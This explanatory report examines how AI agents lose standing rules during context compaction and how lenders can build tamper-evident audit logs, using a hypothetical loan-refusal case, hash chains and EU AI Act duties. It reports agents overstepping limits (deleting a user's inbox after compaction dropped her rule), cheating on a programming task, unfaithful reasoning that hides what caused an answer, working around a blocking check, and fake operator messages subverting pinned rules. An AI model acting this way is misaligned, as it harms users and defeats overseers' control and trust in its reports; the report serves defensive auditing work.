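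They found a similar pattern in 44 coding sessions with real users, in which they identified 269 constraints. Summaries dropped 6.2% of the specifications of what to build (such as "make the button blue"), but 35.9% of the instructions on how to work and 36.8% of the instructions on what to leave alone (such as "don't touch the payment code").

Overall, these summaries kept 81% of the constraints, compared with the 17% that Wang and colleagues found. The real sessions came from Claude Code, and many of the constraints described the product, the kind that summaries preserve best. The 17% figure is probably too low for today's coding agents, but a lender still could not accept losing a third of its prohibitions.

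The study does not establish that missing rules led to cheating. Some agents cheated on the programming task, but they had started before the first compaction. An agent may also leave the rule out of its summary because it is already copying the original program.

A lender could miss the same kind of loss that the benchmarks miss. The agent can recalculate the electrician's income after any number of compactions because her bank statements stay in her folder, but the officer's rule was only in the chat, so a summary could omit it. A dashboard that counts completed files would not show that loss.

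### What no summary can keep

Some loss is unavoidable, however good the summariser is. Tirmazi and colleagues prove this by treating compaction as a message between two people. The sender has seen the whole history and writes one message of limited length. The receiver then has to answer a question from that message alone. Because the sender doesn't know the question in advance, the message has to cover every question that might come. They show that the smallest possible summary for a given set of questions and error rate is exactly as long as the shortest such message, a length computer scientists have long studied as one-way communication complexity.

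For some questions, summarising therefore saves little. Suppose an agent lists the external software packages a program uses, and a user later asks whether any of them appear on a list of packages with known security flaws. The list of flawed packages could include any package, so the summary has to identify every package the program uses. Identifying N packages out of U possible ones takes at least N × log₂(U/N) bits. For 1,000 packages with 64-bit identifiers, the minimum is about 54,000 bits, compared with 64,000 for copying the list.

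Tirmazi and colleagues also tested this in practice. They gave Anthropic's compaction service, running Claude Opus 4.8, a list of 15,000 web addresses and told it that it would later be asked only whether particular addresses were on the list. After compaction, the model got 50% to 56% of the answers wrong, no better than chance. With the full list in view, it got 2% wrong. A Bloom filter, a standard data structure for checking whether an item is in a set, would have been wrong about a third of the time at the same size as the summaries. The summaries described general features of the list, such as its many fake PayPal pages, which are of little use for checking a particular address. The test covers one service and one unusual task, and a different prompt might produce better results.

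None of this explains the loss of a standing rule. The officer's instruction is one sentence long, so even a tight summary has room for it, and it is easy to foresee that the agent will need it to decide whether it may send the refusal. Harnesses can keep such rules even though they can't avoid losing details from a long history.

### Four remedies and their gaps

The simplest remedy is to put the rule in the system message, provided the harness protects that message from compaction. This works well for rules that the lender knows in advance. But the credit officer gives her rule in the chat on day 1, and she probably can't edit the system message. Yue's instruction was in the chat too. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* points out that OpenClaw has a file, MEMORY.md, whose contents survive compaction. The agent wrote Yue's rule into that file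 only after it had deleted the emails.

Pinning extends the same protection to rules from anywhere in the conversation. The harness copies each rule into a separate list, inserts the list word for word after every compaction, and checks that it is still there. In Chen's main tests, this eliminated violations in all seven models. The pinned rule took about 47 tokens, less than 0.5% of a 10,000-token history. Pinning didn't make the agents overcautious. They completed 99% of permitted actions, compared with 90% when the rule was just part of the full history.

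Wang and colleagues got a weaker result from a similar idea. When they repeated the rule in the first message after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. The remaining deletions may be due to the summary itself, because pinning a rule doesn't correct the rest of the summary. In one of their examples, the summary had changed the task to deleting promotional and spam emails, so the agent had both a rule to wait and an instruction to delete.

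The harness also has to identify the rules before it can pin them. Chen's harness had the rule from the start. Wang and colleagues used a separate model call to extract constraints and attach them to the summary, which preserved over 90% of them in all three kinds of history. The ordinary summariser, when asked to pay attention to constraints, kept fewer than 40% in the chat histories, so the separate step seems worthwhile. That step can still miss a rule that nobody stated outright, such as an officer's habit of approving every refusal herself.

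Rules also change. If the officer later decides that refusals below €5,000 no longer need her approval, somebody has to update the list, and the harness has to verify that the change comes from her. Chen found that a message posing as an update from the operator raised violations from zero to 17% even though the rule was pinned, and that attaching a warning to the pinned rule only reduced this to 10%.

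Checking the summary before the agent relies on it can catch errors of other kinds. In *Slipstream*, a system by Chen and colleagues (a different Chen), a judge model does this. The improvement in accuracy comes from the check, since without the judge the same system's accuracy stayed close to that of ordinary compaction. A smaller model can do the judging nearly as well. But the judge receives only two to four steps of work on average, so it could miss either the officer's rule or the promise to the electrician.

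All three remedies try to keep the rule in the model's context, but the model can still break it. In one experiment by Ying and colleagues, agents with the full rules in context broke them in 9% of runs when the forbidden action was available. For actions that are hard to undo, the lender therefore needs an approval gate outside the model, like the block on the refusal letter. If the harness checks for the officer's approval in a record that the agent can't edit, the gate works even if the summary dropped the rule.

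A gate blocks an action only on the routes it covers. The screenshot that Willison describes shows Yue's agent working through terminal commands, so a block on a dedicated "delete email" tool might not have stopped it. Read-only access to the mailbox would have stopped it, and was all the agent needed for a task that called only for suggestions. A gate also can't enforce a condition that software can't test, and "treat applicants with patience" is much harder to test than "no letter without approval".

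Finally, an approval gate depends on what the officer sees when she approves. If the agent shows her a summary with an income of €31,000, she may approve the refusal in good faith, and the harness will send it. To notice the mistake, she would need to know which of the two tax returns the figure came from.

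## Tracing an output back to its sources and settings

A credit officer who wants to know which tax return the €31,000 came from needs a record linking the figure to a document. Drug makers, developers of aircraft software and securities brokers have kept such records for decades, though each industry has to trace different things.

### Drug batches, aircraft software and securities orders

A drug factory records the history of each batch. The eCFR's *§ 211.188 Batch production and control records* (1978) requires the record to include a signed and dated copy of the master record, essentially the approved recipe. The factory must also document every significant step, with the date, the major equipment, the exact lot of each ingredient, the weights, the test results, and the people who did the step and checked it. If tablets from one batch make patients ill, an inspector can trace the ingredient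 lots used in them and look for other batches that contain the same lots.

Two of these entries would suit an AI agent well. When automated equipment performs a significant step, the record must name the person who checked it. The record must also compare the actual yield with the theoretical yield. If a factory weighs in enough material for 100,000 tablets and gets 92,000, it has to account for the other 8,000, even if each entry looks correct on its own. A lender could similarly compare the number of letters in its agent's log with the number its mail server sent. The eCFR's *§ 211.192 Production record review* requires the factory's quality control unit to review and approve the records before the batch leaves.

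Electronic records also fall under the eCFR's *§ 11.10 Controls for closed systems*. A system is closed if the people responsible for its records control who has access. The software must keep a time-stamped audit trail of when operators create, change or delete a record, and a change may not obscure the earlier entry. If an analyst corrects a weight from 5.2 kg to 5.0 kg, the inspector can see both values and the time of the correction. A memory store that overwrites the electrician's income with each new value would not meet this requirement.

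An inspector of aircraft software wants to know why each part of the program exists and whether anything is missing. There are no batches to trace, because every copy of a version is the same. The usual standard is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA issued in December 2011. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) accepts it as one way, but not the only way, to show that software meets the airworthiness rules. A developer who chooses this way must follow the guidance in all applicable respects and give the FAA the development records on request.

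*P10.STM Sample* (2023), a reviewer's checklist for the standard, requires links in both directions between system requirements, high-level software requirements, low-level requirements and source code. Reviewers can follow the links forwards to find requirements that nobody implemented and backwards to find code that no requirement covers. The checklist requires the full chain at levels A to C, where a failure would do the most harm, but at level D it requires only the link between system requirements and high-level software requirements. NASA's *SWE-052* sets a similar rule for the agency's software and adds links to hazards, tests and known defects, so an engineer who changes a requirement can find the tests to repeat.

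A securities order can pass through several firms in a fraction of a second, so no single firm has its whole history. After the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, American regulators took almost five months to publish their full account. In 2012 the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted Rule 613, which requires brokers and exchanges to report when they receive, route, change, cancel or execute an order. Each report carries a time and an identifier so regulators can join reports from different firms into one history. European rules require trading records to identify the person or algorithm responsible for an investment decision.

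An inspector investigating the electrician's complaint would have to reconstruct which documents went into her file, what the agent did with them and who checked the result, much as an inspector would in a drug factory. The inspector would also want to know which of the lender's instructions led to the letter and who had asked for them. Because the model, the mail service and the lender's software may belong to three different firms, their records need a shared identifier.

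### The refusal letter as a graph

In 2013, the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets many of the web's technical standards, published PROV, a standard for describing provenance. PROV represents the history of a result as a graph, a set of points connected by arrows. Each point is an entity, such as a document or figure; an activity, which uses entities and produces new ones; or an agent, which bears responsibility for an activity. The credit officer, the lender and the AI system all count as agents. The arrows point back in time, from a result to what it came from.

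Suppose that on day 21 the loan agent searched its memory store for the applicant's income and got the older tax return. The graph starts at the refusal letter. An arrow leads from the letter to the activity of writing it, and more arrows lead from that activity to what it used: the lender's minimum of €35,000, the letter template and the income of €31,000. The income leads to the search, the search to the older tax return, and the return to the applicant, who uploaded it on day 1. Another arrow connects the writing to the loan agent, and one connects the agent to the lender it acted for.

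The mistake is easy to find in this graph. The corrected return of day 16 has its own point, with an arrow to the applicant who sent it, but no path leads from the letter to that point or to an approval by the officer.

In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) adapt this kind of graph to AI agents. Their graph includes memory entries, tool outputs, retrieval calls and messages between agents, connected by nine types of arrow. They insist on distinguishing influence from support. A false memory entry can cause an action without supporting any claim, so support has to be checked separately. In the loan case, the old return influenced the refusal, but it doesn't support a statement about the electrician's current income, because she had already corrected it.

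Wang and colleagues also point out that two quite different runs can have the same evidence behind their conclusions. A letter's list of sources therefore doesn't show how the agent worked, such as whether it wrote the letter at the first attempt or reworded it after the harness blocked the first version.

The arrows are often guesses. A harness can record that a document was in the context when the model wrote a sentence, but it can't detect whether the model used it. If both tax returns were in the context on day 21, an accurate graph would show possible links from the letter to both. The survey labels such links "candidates", which is sensible because an inspector might otherwise take them for established facts.

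### What a trace has to contain

To build such a graph, the harness has to save certain facts while the agent works. Most of them are impossible to recover later.

| Field | What it would settle in the loan case |
|---|---|
| Model version, as the provider reported it with the answer | Whether the new model of day 12 wrote the letter |
| Settings and version of the harness | Whether the lender had changed anything else before day 21 |
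| Full input, including the system message and the current summary | Whether the officer's rule was still in the context |
| Retrieved documents, with their versions | Which tax return the agent had read |
| Arguments and results of each tool call | What the letter contained and whether the mail server accepted it |
| Failed attempts and retries | Whether the harness had blocked an earlier letter |
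| Approvals, with name, time and what the person saw | Whether the officer had approved this letter |
| Case number and session identifiers | Which sessions belong to the electrician's file |

The full input is probably the most important field to record, because compaction replaces the text that the model works from. A lender that saves only the visible conversation will find the officer's rule in its records and may assume that the model received it on day 21, even if compaction had removed it. Storage isn't the main obstacle, since an agent that makes 50 calls of 100,000 tokens each sends about 20 megabytes of plain text, most of it repeated.

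Privacy is a better reason to hesitate, since the input contains the applicant's bank statements. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that detailed records can conflict with data protection rules that require organisations to keep as little personal data as possible, and they don't offer a worked-out solution. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that the general log should hold only redacted summaries and hashes, with pointers to fuller logs that have stricter access controls. A hash is a short code that software computes from a file, and it changes if the file changes. The lender can later use the hash to prove that the agent read exactly this tax return, but only if somebody still has the return.

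The approvals field should record more than whether approval was given. In Ojewale and colleagues' scheme, an approval includes the name of the person who decided, the reasons, the systems or versions it applies to, any conditions, and supporting documents such as a risk assessment. They are thinking of decisions such as deploying a new model, but the same entries would be useful for a single refusal.

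Their second invented case suggests one more field. A hospital uses an assistant that drafts visit notes, and some patients get their follow-up appointments late. The reviewers want to know how often doctors accepted a draft nearly unchanged, so the hospital has to keep both the draft and the final note. If the lender keeps both versions of its letters, it can see whether its officers ever correct the drafts. A long run of unchanged drafts might mean either that the agent writes well or that nobody is reading them.

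### The five parts of an audit verdict

Knowing the fields doesn't tell the lender how complete its log has to be. Nian and colleagues approach this from the verdict that an auditor has to reach. Its five values, (s, c, ν, r, σ), answer the five questions in their scheme:

- s is the action, here the letter of day 21 with its text and recipient;
- c is the context, including earlier attempts, failures and approvals;
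- ν is the finding that the action complied with a stated rule or violated it;
- r is the responsible part of the system, or the chain from the agent back to the person who gave the authority;
- σ is the protection of the record against later changes.

The values depend on one another. An auditor can't judge compliance without knowing the action and its context, and the other four values are of little use if somebody could have edited the log.

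A log can easily leave out the context of an agent's actions. In one of the paper's examples, an agent queries customer records and sends an email. The log shows both steps, but not that a policy check had blocked a first version of the email or that a person then approved a modified one. Without these facts, an auditor can't tell an ordinary email from an attempt to get around the check. A missing entry could also mean either that no approval took place or that nobody recorded it. The paper suggests that logs may need entries for the start and end of each phase, but treats this as an unsolved problem.

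The paper uses two measures for the action itself. Action coverage is the share of relevant actions that appear in the log. Record fidelity is the share of necessary fields that the log preserves for an action, averaged over the logged actions.

### Ten actions from the electrician's file

Suppose ten actions in the electrician's file are relevant, and an inspector needs four fields for each: the tool, the time, the arguments and the result.

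| Action | What the log contains |
|---|---|
| 1. Read the bank statements (day 1) | All four fields |
| 2. Read the first tax return (day 1) | All four fields |
| 3. Save the officer's rule (day 1) | All four fields |
| 4. Email the applicant about her deadline (day 4) | All four fields |
| 5. File the corrected return (day 16) | All four fields |
| 6. Search for the yearly income (day 21) | Tool and time |
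| 7. Look up the minimum income (day 21) | Tool and time |
| 8. Ask the officer for approval (day 21) | Nothing |
| 9. Send the refusal, which the mail server rejects (day 21) | Nothing |
| 10. Send the refusal again, successfully (day 21) | Tool and time |

The log contains eight of the ten actions, so action coverage is 80%. Five of those eight have all their fields and three have half, so record fidelity is (5 × 1 + 3 × 0.5)/8, or about 81%. Since every action needs the same number of fields, multiplying coverage by fidelity gives the share of all fields that the log preserves, which is 26 out of 40, or 65%.

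Coverage and fidelity are both necessary. A log that recorded only the tool and time for each of the ten actions would have 100% coverage and 50% fidelity, but nobody could tell from it what the agent had read or written.

The two averages of about 80% don't show where the gaps are. For the five actions on day 21, the day the inspector cares about, the log has only 6 of the 20 fields, or 30%. Both measures give a routine file read the same weight as a refusal letter, so a lender would do better to calculate them separately for actions that are hard to undo.

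Coverage is also hard to measure, because the lender can't count the two missing actions from the agent's own log. The lender needs a second source, such as the mail server, which may have its own record of the rejected letter, or the officer, who may remember the request. The factory likewise compares its yield with the material it weighed in.

### One missing field

Now suppose the lender has five rules:

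1. An officer must approve every refusal.
2. That officer must have authority for loans of this size.
3. The approval must be less than a week old.
4. The refusal must rest on the newest tax return.
5. No decision may go out before the applicant's deadline.

The log has no field for approvals, so nobody can tell from it whether the agent followed rules 1, 2 and 3. Rule 4 can't be checked either, because the search result is missing. Only rule 5 can be checked. The day 4 email gives the deadline as day 18, and if the harness has a separate tool for decision letters, the log shows that this one went out on day 21. Adding a field for the approver's name and the time of approval would raise the share of rules that can be checked from 20% to 80%. Even a thousand more entries of the same kind would not change that share.

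Nian and colleagues prove that a rule is undecidable if a field it needs is missing from every relevant step. They admit that this is not a deep result. It follows almost directly from what "needs" means, and a real rule may need fewer fields than it seems to. For instance, if the log reliably shows that no refusal was sent, the agent obeyed rule 1 whether or not the log has a field for approvals.

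Having the field somewhere in the log doesn't guarantee an answer either. If the harness recorded an approval for one refusal letter and not for another, the proof no longer applies, but the inspector still can't decide about the second letter.

The framework covers only rules that software can check, such as "this tool requires prior approval". It doesn't cover a rule against disclosing anything that could identify a customer. The paper also doesn't specify what level of coverage or fidelity is good enough, and its researchers haven't yet carried out a complete audit of a real system with all five parts.

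Aegis, a program from the same research group, provides evidence that good records needn't slow an agent down. It intercepts each tool call before it runs and saves the tool's name, the full arguments, the output, the time and the decision to allow or block the call. Across 1,000 calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, which is small compared with the 1 to 30 seconds a model takes to answer. Aegis recorded which component made each call and in which session, but not the full chain of agents and people behind it.

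### Reconstruction and reproduction

Reconstructing an agent's run means establishing from the records what happened. It differs from reproducing the run, which means giving the agent the same input again and getting the same output. A drug inspector reconstructs how a batch was made from its records and doesn't ask the factory to make it again.

Rerunning a language model on the same input can't reliably reproduce an output, for several reasons. One is that the model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. If "approve" has a probability of 70% and "refuse" 30%, repeated runs will differ. Setting the temperature to zero makes the software always pick the most probable token.

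Even then, outputs can vary because of rounding. Computers store most decimal numbers only approximately, so the order of an addition can change the result. In ordinary double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, whereas 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Providers process requests from many customers together, and the number of requests in a group can change the order in which the chips add numbers. The difference is tiny, but if two tokens are almost equally probable, it can change which one the model outputs. Every later token depends on the earlier ones, so the rest of the text may also differ.

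By day 40, the provider may also have retired the model, and a search of the memory store may return the corrected tax return. The lender can avoid the second problem by replaying the saved tool results instead of running the tools again.

Even without any of this, a good log can show exactly what the model received and what it wrote. It is most useful for showing that something was missing from the input. If the full input of day 21 doesn't contain the corrected return, the model can't have used that return, whatever a new run might produce. The same is true of the officer's rule. Finding either one in the input proves less, because a model doesn't always use everything it receives.

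To investigate the cause, the lender needs to run an experiment. It could run the same saved input 50 times with the officer's rule and 50 times without it, and count how often the agent sends the refusal without asking. If that happens much more often without the rule, the missing rule is a likely explanation for day 21, though the experiment can't prove that this particular run went wrong for that reason. Ojewale and colleagues likewise caution that audit trails show the order of events, but people still have to work out what caused what.

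### The model's own explanation

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text may not show what caused the answer. It is another output of the same model, and nothing in the way the model works ensures that the text describes the calculation that led to the answer.

Ojewale and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Turpin and colleagues showing that a model's explanation of its answer can omit what caused it. The researchers gave models example questions in which the right answer was always option A, then asked new questions. The models tended to choose A even when it was wrong. Their explanations gave plausible reasons for the choice but hardly ever mentioned the pattern that had changed their answers. Across 13 types of task, biases like this one lowered accuracy by as much as 36%. The models were GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, so the figure may not apply to current ones,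 but the general problem remains.

The loan agent's reasoning might include the sentence "I used the applicant's most recent return". An inspector should compare that sentence with the log of retrieved documents and rely on the log if the two differ. The lender should still save the reasoning, or the summary that some providers supply instead, because it can help an investigator decide where to look.

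### Tools for tracing agents

Many companies use OpenTelemetry, an open standard, to trace requests through their software. A trace consists of spans, each representing one operation with a start, an end, and a link to the operation that triggered it. OpenTelemetry's conventions for AI define standard names for the model, settings, token counts and tools. They have separate fields for the model the harness requested and the model that answered, so a lender that uses a general model name could see the switch on day 12.

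But an OpenTelemetry trace has large gaps as an audit record. By default, it leaves out the text of instructions, inputs and outputs, partly to protect personal data. Engineers often keep only a sample of traces to save money. A sample is enough for finding slow software, but an auditor can't use it to examine the electrician's refusal if that trace wasn't kept. At the end of 2025, OpenTelemetry's conventions for AI were still in development and had no standard field for a person's approval.

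Tools from outside suppliers add another gap. Many agents reach them through the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic released in November 2024. It defines how an agent discovers a supplier's tools, calls them and receives the results. The November 2025 version recommends logging tool use for audits, but doesn't include a built-in trace or require the two sides to share a trace identifier. If the lender gets its credit data through such a tool, its trace may end at the request, and the supplier's log may have no reference to the loan file. The lender can link the two records by sending an identifier with each call, if the supplier agrees to store it. Rule 613 requires such a link for securities orders.

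Ojewale and colleagues built a small open-source library that records events in the life of the model itself, such as the start of training, the result of an evaluation and the approval of a release. Each record contains the time, the system, the person or program that acted, and identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment. An industry can add its own conditions, for example that no deployment counts as complete without an earlier approval.

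Nian and colleagues object that the lifecycle trail covers the model's life and not the agent's work, since it has no events for tool calls, retries or the use of other agents. The two types of record complement each other. The trace of the electrician's file would show which model version wrote the letter, and the lifecycle trail would show who had approved that version and based on which tests. But if the provider replaces the model behind a general name, the lender doesn't deploy the new version itself, so there may be no approval to find.

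Research hasn't closed these gaps yet. Wang and colleagues reviewed 71 works and found no benchmark that tests the whole chain from sources to final output. Few of the systems protected their traces against later changes. The team chose the works by following citations from 15 starting points, so it may have missed some systems, and no independent person checked its ratings. Still, Nian and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from a smaller comparison, in which no existing approach covered all five parts of a verdict.

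### Signed credentials and watermarks

Content credentials attach a signed statement of origin to a file. The statement can name the software that made the file and list later edits, and the signature lets anyone check that nobody has altered the file or the statement since. A watermark is a hidden signal in the output itself. In text, it is usually a slight preference for certain words that a reader won't notice but the right software can detect.

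Both can help show that a letter came from the lender's agent, for example if the lender claims it is a forgery. They don't show that the letter is correct, since a refusal with a valid signature can still give the wrong income.

Origin marks are also easy to lose. Copying the text of a letter into an email removes the credentials, and rewording it weakens a watermark. A refusal letter may be too short for a watermark to be detected reliably.

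### Record duties in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act makes logs compulsory for high-risk systems, which include most systems that assess the creditworthiness of individuals. The electrician's loan agent would very likely be one of them. Four provisions deal with its records:

- Article 12 requires that the system can automatically record events throughout its lifetime.
- Article 13 requires instructions for the deployer, including, where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret the logs.
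- Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise.
- Article 26(6) places the same duty on the deployer for the logs under its control.

Banks and other financial institutions that already have to keep records under EU financial services law keep the logs as part of those records.

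Article 12 is much less specific than the drug rules. It requires the log to cover events that help identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system once it is on the market, and supervise its operation. The Act lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must include the time of each use, the database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The Act does not explicitly require a loan agent's log to include the model version, the retrieved documents or the officer's approval.

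These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as credit assessment. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as lifts, the new date is 2 August 2028.

Technical standards are meant to fill in the details, and their slow progress was one of the European Commission's main reasons for proposing the delay. A company that follows a standard the EU has officially adopted for this purpose is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. The European standard prEN 18229-1, which covers logging, transparency and human oversight, and the international standard ISO/IEC 24970, which covers logging by AI systems, were both still drafts at the end of 2025. A lender that builds its log before the standards are final has to choose the fields itself,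 and it can't later add an approval that the harness never recorded.

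## Protecting the record and working with missing logs

After the electrician complains, an employee of the lender could open the agent's log and add the missing approval, dated day 21. If the log is an ordinary database table, the inspector can't tell the new entry from an original one. This also hurts a lender that did everything right, because the inspector has little reason to trust even a genuine approval if the lender could have added it last week.

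### Flight recorders and brokers' records

An aircraft's flight recorders keep their data in a crash-resistant housing, and the crew can't edit it. After an accident in the United States, the airline must preserve the recordings until federal investigators take custody of them, so the company under investigation doesn't keep the evidence. Recordings can still be lost, though. After a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in January 2024, the cockpit voice recorder recorded over the sound of the accident because it kept only the last two hours and nobody switched it off in time.

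Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) governs how securities brokers keep electronic records. From 1997, brokers had to keep these records on storage that allows neither rewriting nor erasing. Since 2023, they may instead use a system that logs every change and deletion, with the time and the person responsible, so that a regulator can recreate the original. They must keep most records for three or six years. A senior officer or an outside company must also promise to give the records to the SEC if the broker doesn't.

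### A hash chain of three records

A hash chain takes fewer resources to make edits detectable. Each record includes the hash of the record before it. Real systems usually calculate the hash with the SHA-256 function, which is too laborious to do by hand, so this example uses a much weaker function that writes the whole record as a number, divides it by 97 and keeps the remainder.

Each record has six digits, two for the hash of the previous record, two for the day and two for a value. The first record has no predecessor, so it starts with 00.

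| Record | Previous hash | Day | Value | Whole record | Its hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Income on the corrected return, in thousands of euros | 00 | 16 | 38 | 001638 | 86 |
| 2. Approvals by the officer | 86 | 21 | 00 | 862100 | 61 |
| 3. Refusals sent | 61 | 21 | 01 | 612101 | 31 |

To check the log, the inspector recalculates each hash and compares it with the copy in the next record. Suppose the employee changes the approvals in record 2 from 00 to 01. The record is now 862101, which has a remainder of 62, but record 3 still contains 61. The employee can change that to 62, but record 3 then becomes 622101 and its hash changes from 31 to 40. In a longer log, he would have to recalculate the hash of every later record.

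The toy function has only 97 possible results, so a forger can find changes that leave the hash unchanged. For example, 97 approvals in record 2 would give a hash of 61 again. SHA-256 has 2²⁵⁶ possible results, and nobody has published two different inputs that give the same result.

Two programs must also write the same record identically, or they will get different hashes. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a proposed log format for AI agents, therefore prescribes one way to order the fields and write the numbers. Its chain otherwise works like the one in the table, with SHA-256 instead of the division.

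### What the chain misses

The last record in a hash chain has no successor to hold its hash. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tampered with a log of 10,000 records at ten positions. A simple chain revealed edits and deletions at every position except the final record. Similarly, *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) reports that its chain revealed altered entries but not entries deleted from the end, because nothing in the log recorded how long it should be. In the electrician's file, the last entry is the refusal letter, which is the entry most likely to be disputed.

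The lender can also rebuild the whole chain so that it is consistent. Software by Bindschaedler and his co-workers took about 48 microseconds to write and chain a record, so rebuilding 10,000 records would take around half a second. According to *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes an authorisation system for agents, only a comparison with a hash stored elsewhere reveals such a rewrite. An inspector who had noted the final hash, 31, on day 21 would see that it was now 40.

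An entry that was false when it was written passes every check. If the harness records an approval that the officer never gave, the chain preserves it like any other entry. An intruder who takes control of the lender's computer can write whatever he wants from then on, although the earlier entries remain protected.

The chain also doesn't reveal when an entry was never written. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly do not aim for completeness, because an action that bypasses the recorder never reaches the log. Sharif's format partly addresses this by requiring high-risk systems to write one record before any action that changes something outside the system and another after it. An approved letter with no recorded result would then be visible in the log. A letter sent by a route that bypasses the recorder would leave neither record, so the lender still has to compare its log with the mail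 server's.

### Signatures, outside timestamps and custody

A digital signature uses two linked keys, a private key that creates the signature and a public key that lets anyone check it. If a gateway between the agent and its tools signs every record, neither the agent nor the company that stores the log can forge an entry, because neither has the gateway's private key. But if the lender runs the gateway, the lender has the key and can rebuild the chain and sign it again. The signature shows who signed a record, but not whether the record is the original.

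An outside timestamp makes it much harder to rewrite the log later. The lender sends the final hash to a timestamp authority, which adds the time, signs both and sends them back without seeing the log. If the lender later rebuilds the chain so that it ends in 40, it has no timestamp from day 21 for that version. The lender can still change anything written since the last timestamp, so nightly timestamps leave up to a day of entries unprotected.

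A dishonest lender could still prepare two logs on day 21, one with an approval and one without, get timestamps for both, and later show the inspector whichever is more convenient. Because each log is consistent on its own, checking the chain doesn't expose the fork. In tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues, the chain revealed none of ten such forks, while a comparison with hashes published earlier revealed all ten. The lender therefore has to publish its hashes somewhere the inspector can see everything it has submitted.

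Their system uses a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company controls. Only the first hash submitted for a batch of records counts, and a different one submitted later is evidence of misconduct. At the fees they assume, publishing hashes for 100,000 records in batches of 100 would cost $2.30 on a low-cost network and $6,885 on Ethereum's main network. They didn't test the alternatives, and they recommend a blockchain mainly for parties that haven't agreed on anyone to trust. A regulator could instead tell lenders which timestamp authority or public log to use.

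An outside party can also hold the log itself, which is the closest equivalent to investigators' custody of a flight recorder. This protects the log against loss as well as editing. With only a hash, an inspector can tell that a log is missing but can't recover it.

### The four-level integrity scale

Nian and colleagues grade the protection of a log from 0 to 3. The last column of the table adds what the log's owner could still do at each level.

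| Level | Protection | What the owner could still do |
|---|---|---|
| 0, none | No way to detect a change | Edit anything |
| 1, append-only | The system prevents deletion and reordering, but no hashes bind the entries | Switch off the restriction, then edit |
| 2, hash-chained | Changing one entry breaks the later links | Rebuild the chain |
| 3, signed | Outsiders can verify entries or batches without relying on the original system | Rebuild the chain and sign it again, if the owner has the key |

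The scale is useful for comparing products, but it ranks techniques regardless of who holds the log or the keys. A level 1 log held by an outside company could be better evidence against the lender than a level 3 log whose key the lender holds. A lender that reports its level should also report who has the signing key and where the final hashes go.

### What protection costs at runtime

Nian's group measured a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds per call for Aegis, and 99% of the 1,000 calls took no more than 23.1 milliseconds extra. At the median, the delay for a file that needs 50 tool calls totals less than half a second. This is evidence against the common objection that checking and signing every action would make agents too slow.

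The paper lists the network trip and the policy check as parts of this measurement but doesn't mention signing. Other tests suggest that signing would add little time. In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, all the checks for a request took about 174 microseconds on one laptop, and verifying signatures took up most of that time.

False alarms would probably be a bigger problem for the lender than the delay. Aegis raised them on six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%), and with so few, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 2.6%. At 1.2%, about 45% of files with 50 calls would have at least one false alarm, if false alarms are independent. Each would hold up the file or need a person to review it, and people who see many false alarms may start approving everything.

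Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in the test, but the researchers who built Aegis also chose the attacks. An attacker who knows how Aegis works might do better. The test doesn't show how Aegis performs when thousands of agents use it at once, or how many false alarms it would raise on a lender's own mix of calls. It also doesn't cover the work of storing the records and keeping the keys safe for years.

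### Drafts of a common log format

Sharif's proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. The latest version found, from 19 August 2026, adds the records made before an action and recommends that a component independent of the agent write the log. It expires on 19 February 2027 unless someone replaces it.

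The draft is not a standard. The IETF's page for the first version, from March, lists it as an individual document with no responsible director, and IETF rules allow people to cite drafts only as "work in progress". The August version still gives August 2026 as the start of the EU's logging duties, although the EU had already postponed them.

Other competing drafts have been submitted to the IETF. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) was updated in September. In AGTP-LOG, the log's operator signs the entries so that an agent can't forge its own history. A supplier that cites any of these drafts to advertise "IETF-compliant" agent logs is claiming too much, but the lender can still use their field lists.

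### How long to keep the data

A provider's records are a poor substitute for the lender's own. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic generally deleted the inputs and outputs of customers who used their models through a programming interface within 30 days, unless a feature or the law required longer storage. If Anthropic had flagged content for breaking its rules, it could keep that content for up to two years. Both companies also offered some business customers zero data retention, which means the provider doesn't store content after answering, except to meet legal duties or address misuse. A lender with such an agreement leaves less of the electrician's data with the provider, but it can't ask the provider for a missing log afterwards.

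Courts can override these periods. In May 2025, a US court hearing the *New York Times*' copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve outputs it would otherwise have deleted, and the duty lasted until September. OpenAI said the order didn't affect customers with zero retention.

The lender's own log falls under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which gives people a right to have their personal data erased, for instance when the organisation no longer needs it. The right doesn't apply to data the organisation must keep by law or needs for a legal claim. If the electrician asks for erasure on day 60, the lender can therefore keep what the AI Act's six-month minimum covers and what it needs to answer her complaint. Keeping copies of her bank statements in case an engineer wants them one day would be harder to justify.

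### Erasing data from a chain

Erasing the contents of record 2 in a hash chain breaks its link to record 3, just as a forgery would. Under Sharif's format, the lender replaces the erased record with a tombstone, a marker that states the reason for the erasure and keeps the original hash, so that checking software accepts the break. But a dishonest lender could remove an embarrassing record the same way and call it a privacy request, so someone outside the team that runs the agent should approve each erasure.

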